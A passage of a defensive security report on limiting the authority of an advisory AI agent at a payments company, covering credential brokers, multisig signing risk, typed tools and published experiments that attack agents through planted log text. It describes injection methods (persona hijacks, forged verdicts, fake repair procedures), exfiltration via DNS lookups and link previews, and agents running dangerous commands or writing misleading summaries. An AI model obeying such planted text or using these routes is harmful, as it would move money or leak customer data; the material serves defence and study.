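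The remedy is to make the broker refuse most requests. Jin and colleagues restrict each grant to particular methods (whether the request fetches or sends data), one host, certain paths on that host and a fixed format for the contents. The payments broker could allow only requests that fetch data from the provider's reporting pages. An instruction to make a payout would then fail even if the agent tried to carry it out. Jin and colleagues also tested whether requests outside the permitted scope would succeed, but none did in any of the three systems, including the two without a broker. Their case for narrow grants therefore rests on the design argument.

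Restricting the destination of authenticated requests prevents a different attack, in which the agent sends one to the attacker's server. In Ganesan's design, the program that runs the agent reads the destination from the live network connection, and each key works for only one service. The model can request an action but cannot choose the address named in the signature. These limits do not prevent misuse of the approved service. Thakker adds that even a simple request to an approved host can carry stolen data in its web address, and that approving a host means trusting the platform but not everything people can write on it.

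Kodathala's aiAuthZ checks who requested an action, which destination limits do not establish. Each user signs every message with a personal key, and the signature also covers the time and a single-use number. The gateway records which user sent the latest verified message and checks every tool call against that user's permissions. A line in a document that claims to come from the owner therefore does not change the agent's authority. The gateway then applies rules on the call's contents, such as approved recipients, and limits how often the agent may use each tool. Its credential broker supplies the secret only if the call passes these checks.

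Kodathala rebuilt nine incidents from a published study of agents under attack. The full aiAuthZ design blocked all nine, while a version that applied rules to the contents of requests but didn't check the user blocked four. In the other five, an impostor requested an action that the real owner was allowed to take. Kodathala wrote the reduced version, so the comparison measures what the identity check adds to aiAuthZ, not how well a rival product performs.

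An identity check will protect the payments agent less. At night an alert, rather than a person's message, starts the agent's work, so the gateway would treat each call as coming from the company's own monitoring system. Calls prompted by text planted in a log would carry the same identity. Kodathala acknowledges that, in general, when an injection operates under the legitimate user's authority, only the rules on contents and frequency limit it.

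Those rules can also block legitimate work, as Kodathala found on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a set of tests that plant hostile instructions in an agent's working material. The gateway allowed payments only to known recipients. It stopped all seven calls that two models made on the attacker's behalf, but no attack succeeded even without it. The share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 100% to 80% for both models because the gateway blocked a legitimate first payment to a new recipient. An advisory agent that only fetches reports makes no payments, so equally strict rules should block much less of its work.

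A gateway also has to be the only route to the tools it protects. When Kodathala left an agent's built-in shell, file and web tools switched on, the model used those for the sensitive action and never called the gateway. Keeping the secrets only on the gateway limits the damage, because tools that bypass it have no secrets to use.

Brokers also collect secrets in one place. In March 2026 attackers compromised LiteLLM, a gateway that thousands of companies use to reach AI models and that holds keys for dozens of services. According to SANS, a security training organisation, they took cloud credentials, API keys and database passwords affecting an estimated 500,000 corporate identities. The payments company can reduce this risk by giving the agent's broker only the one secret it needs and running the broker where the agent cannot read its memory or files. Thakker warns that a vault on the agent's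 own host only moves the secret. The brokers in *CapSeal* and *Caging the Agents* run on the agent's host and rely on the operating system to separate them from the agent. That may be enough against a steered model with a few fixed tools, but Jin and colleagues exclude attackers who fully control the machine.

### Signing shares

The team wanted to give the agent one of the treasury's three signing shares because a human signer is often unreachable at night. One share cannot move money alone, so the request seems safe. To illustrate the effect on risk with invented numbers, suppose an attacker has a 0.02 chance of compromising any one human signer's share and a 0.2 chance of steering the agent, and that these events are independent.

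With three human signers, the attacker needs two or all three of them:

3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ = 0.00118

If the agent replaces one human, the attacker needs both remaining humans, or one of them and the agent:

0.02² + 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 × 0.2 = 0.00824

The risk of theft is about seven times higher if attackers have a 0.2 probability of being able to steer the agent. Even a probability of 0.05 would double the risk.

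| Who must sign | What an attacker needs | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Any two of three humans | Two humans | 0.00118 |
| Any two among two humans and the agent | Both humans, or one human and the agent | 0.00824 |
| Any two among three humans and the agent | Two humans, or one human and the agent | 0.0127 |
| Any two of four humans | Two humans | 0.0023 |
| Two of three humans, and also the agent | Two humans and the agent | 0.00024 |
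| Two of three humans, and also a policy service | Two humans and the service | 0.00001 |

Giving the agent a fourth share while still requiring only two signatures is the worst choice, although it may look the most cautious because nobody loses a share. A fourth human signer would solve the night-time problem but roughly double the original risk. The table assumes that the agent cannot reach a second share. If it can read one stored in the cluster, an attacker only has to steer the agent, and the probability is at least 0.2.

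The assumption of independence makes the agent look safer than it is, because the human signers read its advice. Suppose a steered agent can write a message convincing enough to raise each signer's probability from 0.02 to 0.1. The chance of theft is then 0.0065 with three human signers and no share for the agent, and 0.038 with the agent in place of one human. Withholding the share still makes theft about six times less likely, but the agent's advice alone raises the risk well above 0.00118.

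Requiring the agent's signature as well as two human ones lowers the probability to 0.00024, about a fifth of the figure for humans alone. But the agent can then block every payment, so an attacker who steers it or a failure at the model's provider could stop the company from paying anyone. This is a much wider power than permission to pause one function briefly.

A deterministic policy service can hold the required share instead. It is an ordinary program that checks the transaction against fixed rules and always gives the same answer for the same facts. It does not interpret prose, so a sentence in a log cannot affect its decision. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends placing such rules, including spending caps, approved recipients and time windows, as close to the wallet as possible. A person decides questions of judgement, such as whether an allowed recipient is also appropriate.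 The table gives the service an invented 0.01 chance of compromise, through a software bug or an attacker who edits its rules.

The service can also block every payment if it crashes. The company can prevent this by letting all three humans sign together without it, which raises the probability of theft only from 0.00001 to about 0.00002. Both figures assume that a working service refuses every fraudulent transfer, but it would sign one that stayed under the cap and went to an approved recipient. Adding a recipient therefore needs its own approval, which will delay legitimate first payments to new recipients.

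The agent doesn't need a key share to do any of this. It can report that a proposed transfer looks wrong, and the human signers can refuse to sign. *ChainIT Transaction Truth* (2026) distinguishes whether the right officers have approved a payment from whether enough key holders have signed it. The officers may hold no key shares, and the key holders may have no authority to approve payments. If the agent held a share, its signature would count towards the required number, even though nobody in the company had decided that its opinion should count as approval.

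### What a hardware keystore enforces

The human signers and the policy service can keep their keys in a hardware keystore, a device or chip that creates a private key, signs with it internally and never releases it. An attacker therefore has no key file to copy. But the keystore signs whatever arrives through a valid session, because it cannot check whether anyone intended the request. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) describes this as another confused deputy.

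Sambrook and Sovio, who work at Huawei, tested this on three models by hiding instructions in the documents the models read. Most runs used a software emulation of the hardware. The attacker obtained a signature in 18 of 108 trials with the keystore in place but the surrounding checks off, and got the key itself in 8 of 36 trials where it was an ordinary file, for a combined success rate of 18.1%. With the keystore and all the checks active, none of 144 attacks succeeded.

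A simple hash check stopped the unwanted signatures. Before the agent reads anything from outside, the operator computes a hash of the exact document to sign and registers it through a channel the agent cannot use. The system then refuses to sign anything with a different hash. With a real security chip, the keystore and the fixed checks took about 350 milliseconds per signature, which hardly matters for a treasury transfer.

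The system also included a second language model that checked whether each request matched the user's intention. When Sambrook and Sovio gave the substitute document a plausible name, such as one that presented it as the final approved version of the expected contract, this model did not block the request in any of 60 trials. They conclude that the system must ask a person whenever the operator has not registered a document in advance.

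They suggest using the same method for payments by fixing the amount and recipient before an agent reads the invoice, then comparing the transaction with those values. They did not test this. For the payments company, it would suit payroll and regular suppliers, where someone knows the amount and recipient beforehand. The finance team would enter these details, and the executor would refuse any transfer that differed, whatever the agent had recommended. An unexpected bill has no details to enter in advance, so the transfer has to wait for a person.

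## Which tools and execution interfaces to withhold

Even if the payments team chooses every credential carefully, it would lose most of the benefit by giving the agent a shell, because the agent could do anything its account permits, including things nobody on the team has thought of. Reviewers cannot predict the agent's actions by examining the language model because, as Christodorescu and colleagues explain, the model can compute so many different functions that it represents all possible programs at once. Reviewers can check the agent's list of tools, but that only helps if each tool does something specific.

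A shell is risky even when the agent's account has few permissions. It runs on a machine with files, a network connection and other software, any of which may give access to a credential the team never gave the agent, so the agent's effective authority depends on everything on that machine.

Other generic tool interfaces have the same fault. The team can replace most of them with typed read tools that each do one job and accept only certain kinds of value.

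| Generic interface | Why nobody can list what it might do | Typed replacement for the payments agent |
|---|---|---|
| Shell | It runs any program on the machine, in any combination | Return a service's status and recent restarts |
| Raw SQL | It runs any statement the database login permits | Count refunds per customer code between two times |
| Open HTTP client | It sends any data to any address | Fetch one named report from the payment provider |
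| Code interpreter | It runs any program the model can write | Compare a metric with the same hour last week |
| Tool server whose list can grow | Its operator can add or redefine tools later | A fixed list of tools that the team has approved |

The code interpreter is the hardest of these to give up, because an agent looking for odd refunds may need a calculation that nobody wrote in advance. The team can let the agent keep one in a sandbox with no credentials or network connection, and pass in only the figures the agent has to analyse. Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, recommends a new sandbox for each session so that nothing left behind by one session can affect the next.

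Teams can easily overlook changes to a tool server after they approve it. The agent's program asks the server which tools it offers, and the model uses the server's descriptions to decide how to use them. Whoever runs the server can rewrite those descriptions at any time. In an example from Podala Narasimha, an outside server changes a description months after approval, adding an instruction to read a secret and include it in a request to that server. A gateway can catch this by storing a hash of each description at approval and blocking the server if the hash changes. But the program behind an unchanged description could still behave differently, so Podala Narasimha would also accept tool servers only from an internal registry of signed software.

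### Read-only labels that allow writes

Many teams keep the generic tool and put a filter in front of it. For raw SQL, the filter is often a read-only mode, in which the tool server inspects each query and blocks any that would change data. The server then has to detect every way a query can change data in that database, and several published servers missed some.

In August 2026 AWS, Amazon's cloud business, reported in *CVE-2026-18954* (2026) that the read-only mode of its tool server for the DocumentDB database allowed queries that write their results back to the database (a CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws). It published two more notices in September about its tool server for PostgreSQL. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026), the server's list of forbidden inputs was incomplete, so text planted in the material it processed could change data. The flaw in AWS's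 *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) was worse, because planted text could run operating-system commands on the machine hosting the database. Apache, the foundation that maintains the Doris database, published advisories in November 2025 and April 2026 about ways around the restrictions in its own tool server. These notices are not evidence that anyone exploited the flaws.

AWS's *CVE-2026-85788* (2026), a similar notice about a MySQL server, describes the read-only mode as "a best-effort safeguard" and says the effective boundary is the database user's permissions. The payments team should therefore create a database user that cannot write, and treat any filter as an additional safeguard. Raw SQL would still let the agent read every table that user can read, which is a reason to prefer a typed tool even when the agent cannot write.

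Filters can also fail to run. AWS's *CVE-2026-16584* (2026) describes a tool server that runs commands on a customer's cloud account and has an optional policy to block some of them. If the server could not load the policy data when it started, it kept running and skipped the check on every request. Fokou's Shield blocks an action when a check crashes. This is the better choice for an advisory agent, because the company only loses some answers until somebody repairs the check.

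Permissions can have misleading names. Each machine in a Kubernetes cluster runs a program called the kubelet, which manages the containers (isolated programs) on that machine and supplies their metrics and logs. Monitoring tools often received read access through a permission called nodes/proxy to collect this data. Kubernetes (2026) acknowledged in its announcement of version 1.36 that this read access also lets its holder run commands in any container on the machines the holder can reach. The kubelet treats opening the connection as a read and doesn't separately check whether the holder may send commands over it.

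Helton, who reported the problem to the project, found that it affected 69 Helm charts (ready-made installation packages). The project closed the report because the permission was working as intended. An engineer who installed one of those packages could reasonably have described the result as read-only monitoring.

Version 1.36 finished introducing narrower permissions, including separate ones for metrics and statistics that do not allow commands. Because the kubelet still accepts the old permission to keep existing tools working, the payments team has to replace the grant as well as upgrade. If it leaves nodes/proxy in place, a steered agent could run commands inside the payment programs and collect any secrets they hold. Kubernetes warns that those commands may not appear in the logs.

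### A typed tool for error logs

Suppose the agent needs error logs for one service over a given period. The team could define this tool:

```
fetch_error_logs
  service:    checkout, refunds, payouts or ledger
  start:      a time in UTC
  end:        a time in UTC, after start, at most 6 hours later
  limit:      a whole number from 1 to 500

returns
  lines:      time, error code, redacted message
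  truncated:  true or false
```

The model supplies four values and has nowhere to put a command, a table name or a web address. The tool server inserts the values into a query that an engineer wrote, and passes them to the log store as data. If an attacker gets the model to add query language to the service name, the name no longer matches any on the list and the call fails.

| What the system checks | Where | What happens if it fails |
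|---|---|---|
| The agent may use this tool | Gateway between the agent and its tools | The tool does not run |
| The service is on this agent's list | Gateway, then the log store's own permissions | No logs come back |
| The times are valid and at most six hours apart | Gateway | The agent gets an error and can try again |
| The limit is between 1 and 500 | Tool server | The agent gets an error and can try again |
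| The messages contain no passwords, tokens or card numbers | Tool server, before it returns the lines | It masks the value |

Checking the service twice protects against different failures. Surapani and colleagues compare places where a system can check a tool call and find that each has a blind spot. A check beside the model can inspect the arguments but misses any call that takes another route. The service that holds the data can check every request that reaches it, but often the credential tells it only who is calling, not the reason for the request. If someone misconfigures the payments gateway, the log store will still refuse to return the treasury's logs.

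Agent frameworks do not normally include these argument checks. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an audit of three frameworks. All three controlled which tools the model could use, but by default none checked the values passed to those tools. A team that chooses a short list of tools in a framework may therefore overestimate how much it has restricted the agent.

The "truncated" field in the tool's output matters because agents tend to trust tool output. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also describes a test called ToolMaze, in which agents recovered worst from tool failures when a tool returned plausible but corrupted data with no error code. If the payments tool cut off its output after 500 lines without marking it as truncated, the agent might conclude that there were no later errors.

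Typed tools take work to build, and an unusual incident may raise a question that none of them can answer. An engineer then has to run the query, and can turn it into a new tool if the question recurs. Typed tools also don't suit agents that work by clicking through a browser. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that fine-grained policies need tools with clear meanings, and a click on a web page has no fixed meaning. If the payments agent needs figures from a dashboard, it should get them through a typed tool rather than a browser logged in as an engineer.

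### Five levels of restriction

Surapani and colleagues describe five levels at which a system can limit an agent's privilege: which tools the agent has, when it can call them, what arguments it can pass, what data it gets back and what it can delegate to other agents.

The tool inventory determines which tools the agent can use. The payments agent has tools for reading logs, metrics and refund counts and one for posting a report, but none for issuing refunds or restarting programs. This is the easiest level to review, but Surapani and colleagues warn that a short list does little if each tool on it is too powerful. For example, a list with only a raw SQL tool can still give the agent too much access.

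Invocation rules limit a tool to the steps that need it. An investigation of refunds does not need the treasury wallet's signing history, so the gateway could make the tool that reads this history available only for wallet alerts. The order of calls can also matter. Reading a customer's record and sending a message may each be acceptable, but an agent that reads the record first could then send it to a stranger. Such rules may have to change during an investigation. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes Progent, a system in which a language model drafts and updates rules about tools and arguments. A fixed program enforces the rules, and any update that would widen the agent's privileges needs approval.

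Checking a tool call's arguments stops an attacker from misusing a tool that the agent legitimately needs. In an example from *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026), a user asks an agent to pay the recipient named in a bill, but a hostile message persuades it to pay the same amount to a different account. A check on the tool's name would not stop this payment, because the agent uses the right tool. ToolFence compares the recipient with the one in the bill and blocks the payment. On AgentDojo, with the model Qwen3-max, it reduced the attack success rate from 21.2% to 0%.

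The payments agent makes no payments, but its reporting tool still sends data to a recipient. If the model can choose that recipient, an instruction planted in a log could make it send the refund data to an outside address. The team should fix the recipient as the on-call channel and remove that argument from the tool. ToolFence would help less here because it derives what to allow from a user's request, and an alert doesn't include one, so the team has to write those rules beforehand.

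Limiting the data returned, such as by replacing customer names with codes, keeps the agent from seeing more than it needs. Surapani and colleagues warn that answers that are harmless separately can still reveal something when combined. One tool may show that a customer received a refund at 01:52, and another that the only refund at that minute went to a small town. Together, these might identify the customer even though both tools masked the name. They found no settled solution, though limiting how finely the agent can divide the data by time and place would help.

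Removing the refund tool from the payments agent would achieve little if it could ask a colleague's agent to issue the refund. Surapani and colleagues describe a case in which a user asks an agent only to summarise invoices. A message in the inbox asks for a payment, and the agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that its own task was read-only. The finance agent has a valid credential and pays. *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that authority in such systems passes along a chain of agents, and that an attacker can target each of them. An agent that receives a delegated task should also receive the limits of the original task, or the payments agent should be unable to send it tasks.

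### Separate readers and planners on Kubernetes

Podala Narasimha's reference architecture, published in October 2026, combines many of these restrictions for agents that operate Kubernetes clusters. It assumes that an attacker has already taken over the agent and can choose all its tool calls.

The architecture splits the agent into a reader, which examines logs and other untrusted text, and a planner, which decides what to propose. Each has its own identity and runs in its own pod, the unit in which Kubernetes runs containers. The reader has only read tools and returns a structured summary. The planner receives this summary as quoted data and never sees the raw logs. Neither the reader nor the planner can contact the Kubernetes control interface directly. Their requests go through a gateway to tool servers, which hold the credentials. The log tools remove keys, tokens and personal data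 before they return anything.

In one of Podala Narasimha's scenarios, an attacker uses a log line to instruct any agent that reads it to free capacity by reducing the checkout service to zero running copies. The agent that reads the log sees the line, but the planner gets only the summary. If the planner still proposes the change, the gateway blocks it because its rules forbid setting the number of copies to zero. If the gateway is misconfigured, the cluster rejects the request under the same rule.

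Podala Narasimha sorts tools into those that observe, those that propose a change for review, and those that act. Because its agent only advises, the payments company can withhold every tool that acts, including the one that changes the number of copies.

The full design gives the reader some outbound network access, although the reader's description says it has none. The reader has to send text to a language model, so the network rules allow a connection to the model provider. Podala Narasimha accepts that whatever the agent reads goes to that provider. The sample rules for agent pods also let the pods look up any domain name. An attacker who controlled the reader's program could encode data in the names it looked up and receive that data on a server that answers for those names. The company could close this gap by allowing lookups only for the few names the reader needs.

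Podala Narasimha reports no measurements, so the case for the architecture rests on reasoning about each attack. The summary is an obvious weak point in the separation. A steered reader could report that the errors are harmless, and the planner would have no raw logs to check this against. Podala Narasimha relies on human review to catch misleading summaries. The engineer on call therefore needs direct access to the original log lines through a link that the tool server generates, instead of relying on the reader's account of them.

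The split has drawbacks even when nobody attacks. The planner doesn't see details that the reader leaves out, such as the exact wording of an unfamiliar error. Without outside access, neither agent can look up a vendor's documentation, though the company could keep copies of the manuals it uses most inside its own network.

### Moving data out without a way in

If a copy of the data is enough, the agent needs no connection to the system it watches. Government agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), recommend this separation for operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and generators (*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, 2025).

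An AI system usually gets plant data by connecting to the plant's network and requesting it. This requires lasting access, which an attacker who takes over the AI system could use. CISA prefers that the plant push the data out, so that the AI system never needs lasting access to the control network. When the data has to reach a business network, CISA recommends one-way transfer and an audited staging buffer, an intermediate store where the operator can log the data that passes through.

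The guidance gives the example of a system that predicts when equipment will need maintenance. The system has read-only access to data outside the control network, and its output is a recommendation. For passive systems like this, CISA suggests putting recommendations through the plant's existing change process. A person then carries them out with the plant's ordinary controls.

The payments company could do much the same. A small program inside the cluster would remove card numbers and secrets from selected logs and metrics, then copy them to a separate store. The agent would have a credential for that store and none for the cluster, so a mislabelled cluster permission could not give it more access than the team intended. The agent also could not obtain the database login or the provider's API secret, as long as the export program removed them from anything it copied.

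This arrangement makes it harder for the agent to follow up a lead, because it can only search what the company decided to export, and the copy may be a few minutes old. If the cause of the failed refunds is in a setting that the program does not copy, the agent has to ask an engineer to look. One-way transfer also does not protect the agent from hostile text, because a line that an attacker plants in a log is copied with the rest of the log.

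### Letting the model choose from a closed list

Typed tools restrict what an agent can ask for, and the same method can restrict what it recommends. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to security monitoring. The system collects events from many machines, groups them into incidents and uses a language model to propose a response.

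The model cannot write commands. It chooses an intent from a closed list: block an IP address, kill a process, quarantine a file, delete a file, disable a user or run a custom script from a stored template. It also supplies the target, such as the address to block. The central server checks that the intent is on the list and the target has the right format, then puts the target into a command template for the machine's operating system. Before the command runs, the system checks that it uses an approved program and contains no characters that could turn it into a different command. An attacker who steers the model can still affect the choice of intent and target.

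Koutidis and colleagues tested the design with a small open model by simulating attacks on a live system. Three kinds of attack produced 54 alerts, and the model proposed 41 actions.

| Simulated attack | Alerts | What the model proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated password guessing | 26 | 36 blocks on the attacker's address, all correct |
| A program that gives the attacker a remote shell | 14 | One instruction to kill a process, with the wrong target |
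| Misuse of a valid account | 14 | Four blocks on the attacker's address, none to disable the account |

The system carried out none of these actions because it was in a mode that required manual approval for everything. The test therefore shows what the model would propose, but it is weaker evidence that the checks would stop a bad command. Koutidis and colleagues say that the format check would have rejected the wrong process target, and that the closed list kept the last set of mistakes within safe actions. The second claim seems too generous, because the list includes deleting files and disabling users, which can do serious damage if the target is wrong.

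The main weakness is that the format check tests whether a target looks like an IP address, but not whose address it is. In the account-misuse test, the model seemed to pick the most prominent address in the log. An attacker who got the payment provider's address into that position might get the agent to recommend blocking it. The recommendation would pass the format check, and if anyone carried it out, the company could no longer take payments. A list of addresses that the system must never block would prevent this mistake, but a person would still have to judge recommendations to block any other address.

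The design also includes a proxy that uses a language model to screen text for hidden instructions. With the proxy, the system detected 94.5% of 200 hostile log entries, compared with 25.0% for the model alone. The median time per call rose from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds. The improvement in detection comes from the proxy, so it is not evidence of how well the closed list works.

A closed list suits an advisory agent because it makes recommendations easier to check. An engineer can check "block this address" against a known list more easily than they can check a paragraph of advice and a pasted command. But the available options may influence what the agent proposes. Koutidis and colleagues acknowledge that their list favours containing an attack over repairing the cause, for example by installing a patch. The payments company could include "none of these" as a choice, with a space for an explanation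 that only a person reads.

### Recommendations that carry themselves out

The payments agent's output could trigger an action that the agent has no tool for, just as the alert in OpenZeppelin's guide paused a contract. The trigger could be a ticket, a merge request, a message or a link.

Suppose the company's deployment software restarts a service whenever a ticket receives the label "restart approved". An agent that can label tickets can then restart services, even though it has only ticket tools. The company should reserve that label for people and check who applied it before the restart begins.

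A merge request proposes a change to code or configuration that someone else can accept. Podala Narasimha lets agents open merge requests without approval because a person reviews each one before it takes effect. But some companies configure their software to accept small changes automatically once the tests pass, and another program then deploys them, so opening a request may be enough to change the live system. Even when a person must accept the change, many companies run tests as soon as the request arrives. Those tests may run code from the request before anyone has reviewed it, sometimes with access to secrets. The company should require a person to accept the agent's changes, and test them without any production credentials.

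Messages are a risk when other agents read them. If the payments agent posts "customer 4471 is owed a refund" in a channel that the finance agent monitors, the finance agent may issue the refund. Podala Narasimha lists this among the threats to agents that communicate, since one agent can relay an injected instruction to another. Checking the sender's identity doesn't help, because the message does come from the payments agent. The finance agent has to treat the message as information and require separate authorization to pay, such as a request that a member of the finance team has approved.

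An agent that has no tool for sending data outside the company can still leak it through a link. If an attacker steers the agent, it could write a report containing a web address that ends in a customer's details. When an engineer clicks the link, the browser sends those details to the attacker's server. Some chat programs fetch a preview of every link or load images automatically, so nobody has to click. The reporting tool can prevent this by removing outside addresses and turning off previews. For links to the company's own dashboards, the model can supply the dashboard's name and the tool can build the address. Because reports will no longer link to outside documentation, engineers will have to search for it themselves.

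The team can find such paths by tracing each of the agent's outputs to every program that reads it and checking what that program would do if nobody intervened. Those actions count toward the agent's effective authority only as far as the agent's text can influence them. If a label starts one fixed job that restarts the checkout service, the team should count the agent as able to restart checkout. If the deployment software runs commands copied from the ticket's text, the agent can do everything that software's account permits.

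## Experiments that attack agents through the logs they read

An outsider can write text into a company's logs by sending a request that fails. Suppose a customer asks the payments company for a refund on an order that doesn't exist. The refund program logs an error that includes whatever the customer entered as the order number, so that an engineer can work out what went wrong. If the customer entered a sentence, it goes into the log too. The monitoring agent may read it a few minutes later, perhaps while investigating a rise in errors that the same customer caused on purpose.

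Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (2025), tried this on a demonstration social network (AIOps is the use of AI to run IT systems). They sent 120 malformed requests without knowing which ones the programs would log, and their text ended up in 29 telemetry records. In one request, they tried to follow a nonexistent user whose name was the planted text, and the program logged the name.

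The programs were logging correctly, since an error record would be much less useful without the input. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) makes a similar point about cloud storage, where whoever sends a request chooses the file names and browser description that the provider records. Decoys, the fake resources that defenders set up to attract intruders, add to the problem if they accept uploads, because an intruder can write anything there and expect a defender to read it.

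### LogJack: agents that can run commands

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested agents that debug cloud systems and can run commands on them. The benchmark has 42 payloads, each a piece of text placed among realistic log lines. Of these, 32 contain an attack and 10 are harmless controls, such as a report on a resolved incident that lists the repairs someone already made.

| Where Shah placed the text | Attacks | Harmless controls |
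|---|---|---|
| Application logs | 13 | 4 |
| Error reports in a store of settings | 6 | 2 |
| Output from building and testing software | 6 | 2 |
| Audit records of account activity | 3 | 0 |
| Logs from small on-demand programs | 4 | 2 |

The attacks were designed to make the agent widen someone's permissions, send data out, change settings, create resources or run the attacker's program. Some were openly worded as overrides of the agent's instructions. Others imitated a company's repair procedures, with invented procedure numbers, or split the command across several lines.

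Each agent had three tools for reading and two for running commands. The test program intercepted every command, so none of them ran. Shah tried eight models with three prompts. The "active" prompt told the agent to investigate and fix problems. The "passive" prompt added that it should report its findings and not carry out any fixes, while the "encouraged" prompt told it to carry out fixes directly. Shah ran each attack five times, which gave 160 trials for each model under each prompt.

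Shah measured two rates. The hijack rate is the share of trials in which the agent's first dangerous command exactly copied the planted one. The influence rate is the share of trials in which the agent gave any dangerous command, including ones the model devised itself.

| Model | Hijack rate, active prompt | Influence rate, active prompt | Dangerous commands on harmless controls, active prompt | Hijack rate, passive prompt |
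|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 never copied a planted command, but it issued a dangerous command in 19.4% of the attack trials and in none of the control trials, so the planted text probably prompted those commands. Claude Opus 4.6 issued dangerous commands slightly more often in the control trials than in the attack trials, so much of its influence rate may come from a general readiness to make repairs. The influence rates are rougher than the hijack rates because Shah identified dangerous commands by matching text patterns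 without validating the patterns.

Recognising an attack did not reliably stop a model from doing harm. Sonnet flagged the injection in 115 of its 160 active trials, including some in which it still ran a dangerous command. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro noticed that a payload was suspicious and removed the web address that would have received stolen data, but still issued the rest of the command, which would have changed a production setting.

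Under the passive prompt, seven of the eight models almost stopped copying planted commands, and none of the eight issued a dangerous command on the controls. Llama still copied the attacker's command in 30% of trials. On the six attacks that tried to run the attacker's program, it copied the command in 7 of 30 trials, compared with 29 under the active prompt. The payments company should tell its agent not to make repairs, since the instruction has almost no downside. But if the agent also has a shell, the company is relying on the model to follow that instruction, and switching models could remove that protection even if nobody changes a permission.

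Commercial filters barely helped. Microsoft's caught one of the 32 attacks and Google's caught none, while Amazon's did not inspect the results of tool calls. An open-source classifier caught one attack and wrongly flagged a control. The filters detected the same attacks when Shah removed the log formatting, so the ordinary log text around the attacks seems to have hidden them.

The differences between models are large enough to take seriously, but Shah's confidence intervals for the rates are probably too narrow. They treat all 160 trials per model as independent, although each model faced the same 32 handwritten attacks five times.

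### Poisoning the Watchtower: agents with no tools

Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested a model that has no tools. It reads a security log entry and labels it, summarises it or recommends a response, so it can only do harm by giving a wrong answer. They tested every combination of four kinds of attack, four levels of defence and these three tasks, for a total of 48 conditions. Each condition used 200 synthetic log entries, 120 of them malicious. In each malicious entry, they planted the attack text in one field that an outsider could control.

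In a direct override, the attacker tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions. In a persona hijack, the attacker poses as someone in authority, such as a security administrator who has already cleared the entry. Context manipulation involves imitating the formatting that marks the end of a log entry and then adding a forged verdict. An obfuscated payload is an instruction disguised as encoded data.

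Direct overrides never changed a label and affected at most 15% of summaries. Obfuscated payloads failed in every condition. The other two attacks worked much better.

| Task | Attack | No defence | Marked fields | Marked fields and filter | Marked fields and fixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Persona hijack | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Label | Context manipulation | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
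| Summary | Persona hijack | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summary | Context manipulation | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Recommendation | Persona hijack | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Recommendation | Context manipulation | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

"Marked fields" were each surrounded by tags, and the prompt included an instruction to treat their contents as untrusted data. The filter also replaced suspicious phrases before they reached the model. With fixed answers, the model's output had to match one of a few set labels or sentences.

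Pandey and Bhujang report that the average success rate across all four attacks fell from 26.6% with no defence to 11.8% with fixed answers. That average includes two attacks that hardly ever worked. The other two, persona hijacks and context manipulation, succeeded 23.5% of the time on average with fixed answers, which is a better guide to what a competent attacker could expect.

Fixed answers also did worse than marked fields alone against persona hijacks on the labelling task. Planted text can still affect which answer the model chooses, as with the closed list of responses that Koutidis and colleagues used.

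Summaries were the easiest output to corrupt because the model has to select which details matter. In the condition where 96% of attacks succeeded, Pandey and Bhujang counted no summaries that explicitly labelled the entry benign. The summaries left out the attack, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act. A program that searched them for the word "benign" would therefore have missed nearly all the successful attacks. (The one summary they print from this kind of attack does call the entry benign, so their count may be too low.) This is a serious problem for the payments company because its agent mainly produces summaries for the engineer on call. Pandey and Bhujang suggest requiring the model to cite the specific fields that support any benign verdict. The engineer could then see that the verdict rested on something an outsider had typed.

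### Do newer models resist these attacks?

Pandey and Bhujang tested only GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and acknowledge that their results are a snapshot. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) compared GPT-4o-mini with GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and another reasoning model at ordinary triage, using 135 alerts from two public datasets, and found that the more advanced models consistently did better. But a model that classifies ordinary alerts well may still treat a forged note from an administrator as genuine, so this comparison doesn't settle whether newer models resist these attacks better.

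*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested this more directly by running the same alerts with and without planted text on Gemini 4 and a lighter model, Flash-Lite. When the text was in half of the attacker-writable fields, neither model closed an alert because of it. When it was in every such field of the attack's own events, Flash-Lite closed one alert because of it and kept open three that it would otherwise have closed. Gemini 4 closed none and rated the altered cases more suspicious.

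These results are encouraging but rest on few cases. In the first test, planted text reached Flash-Lite in only 13 cases and Gemini 4 in only 7 cases. The texts were fixed and mostly blunt, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions or to disable alerting. Such strings are a weak test, according to the study. Blunt orders also failed against GPT-4o-mini. The test therefore doesn't show whether a 2026 model would resist a forged administrator's note or text an attacker had tailored to the system.

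### AIOpsDoom: planted text that suggests a repair

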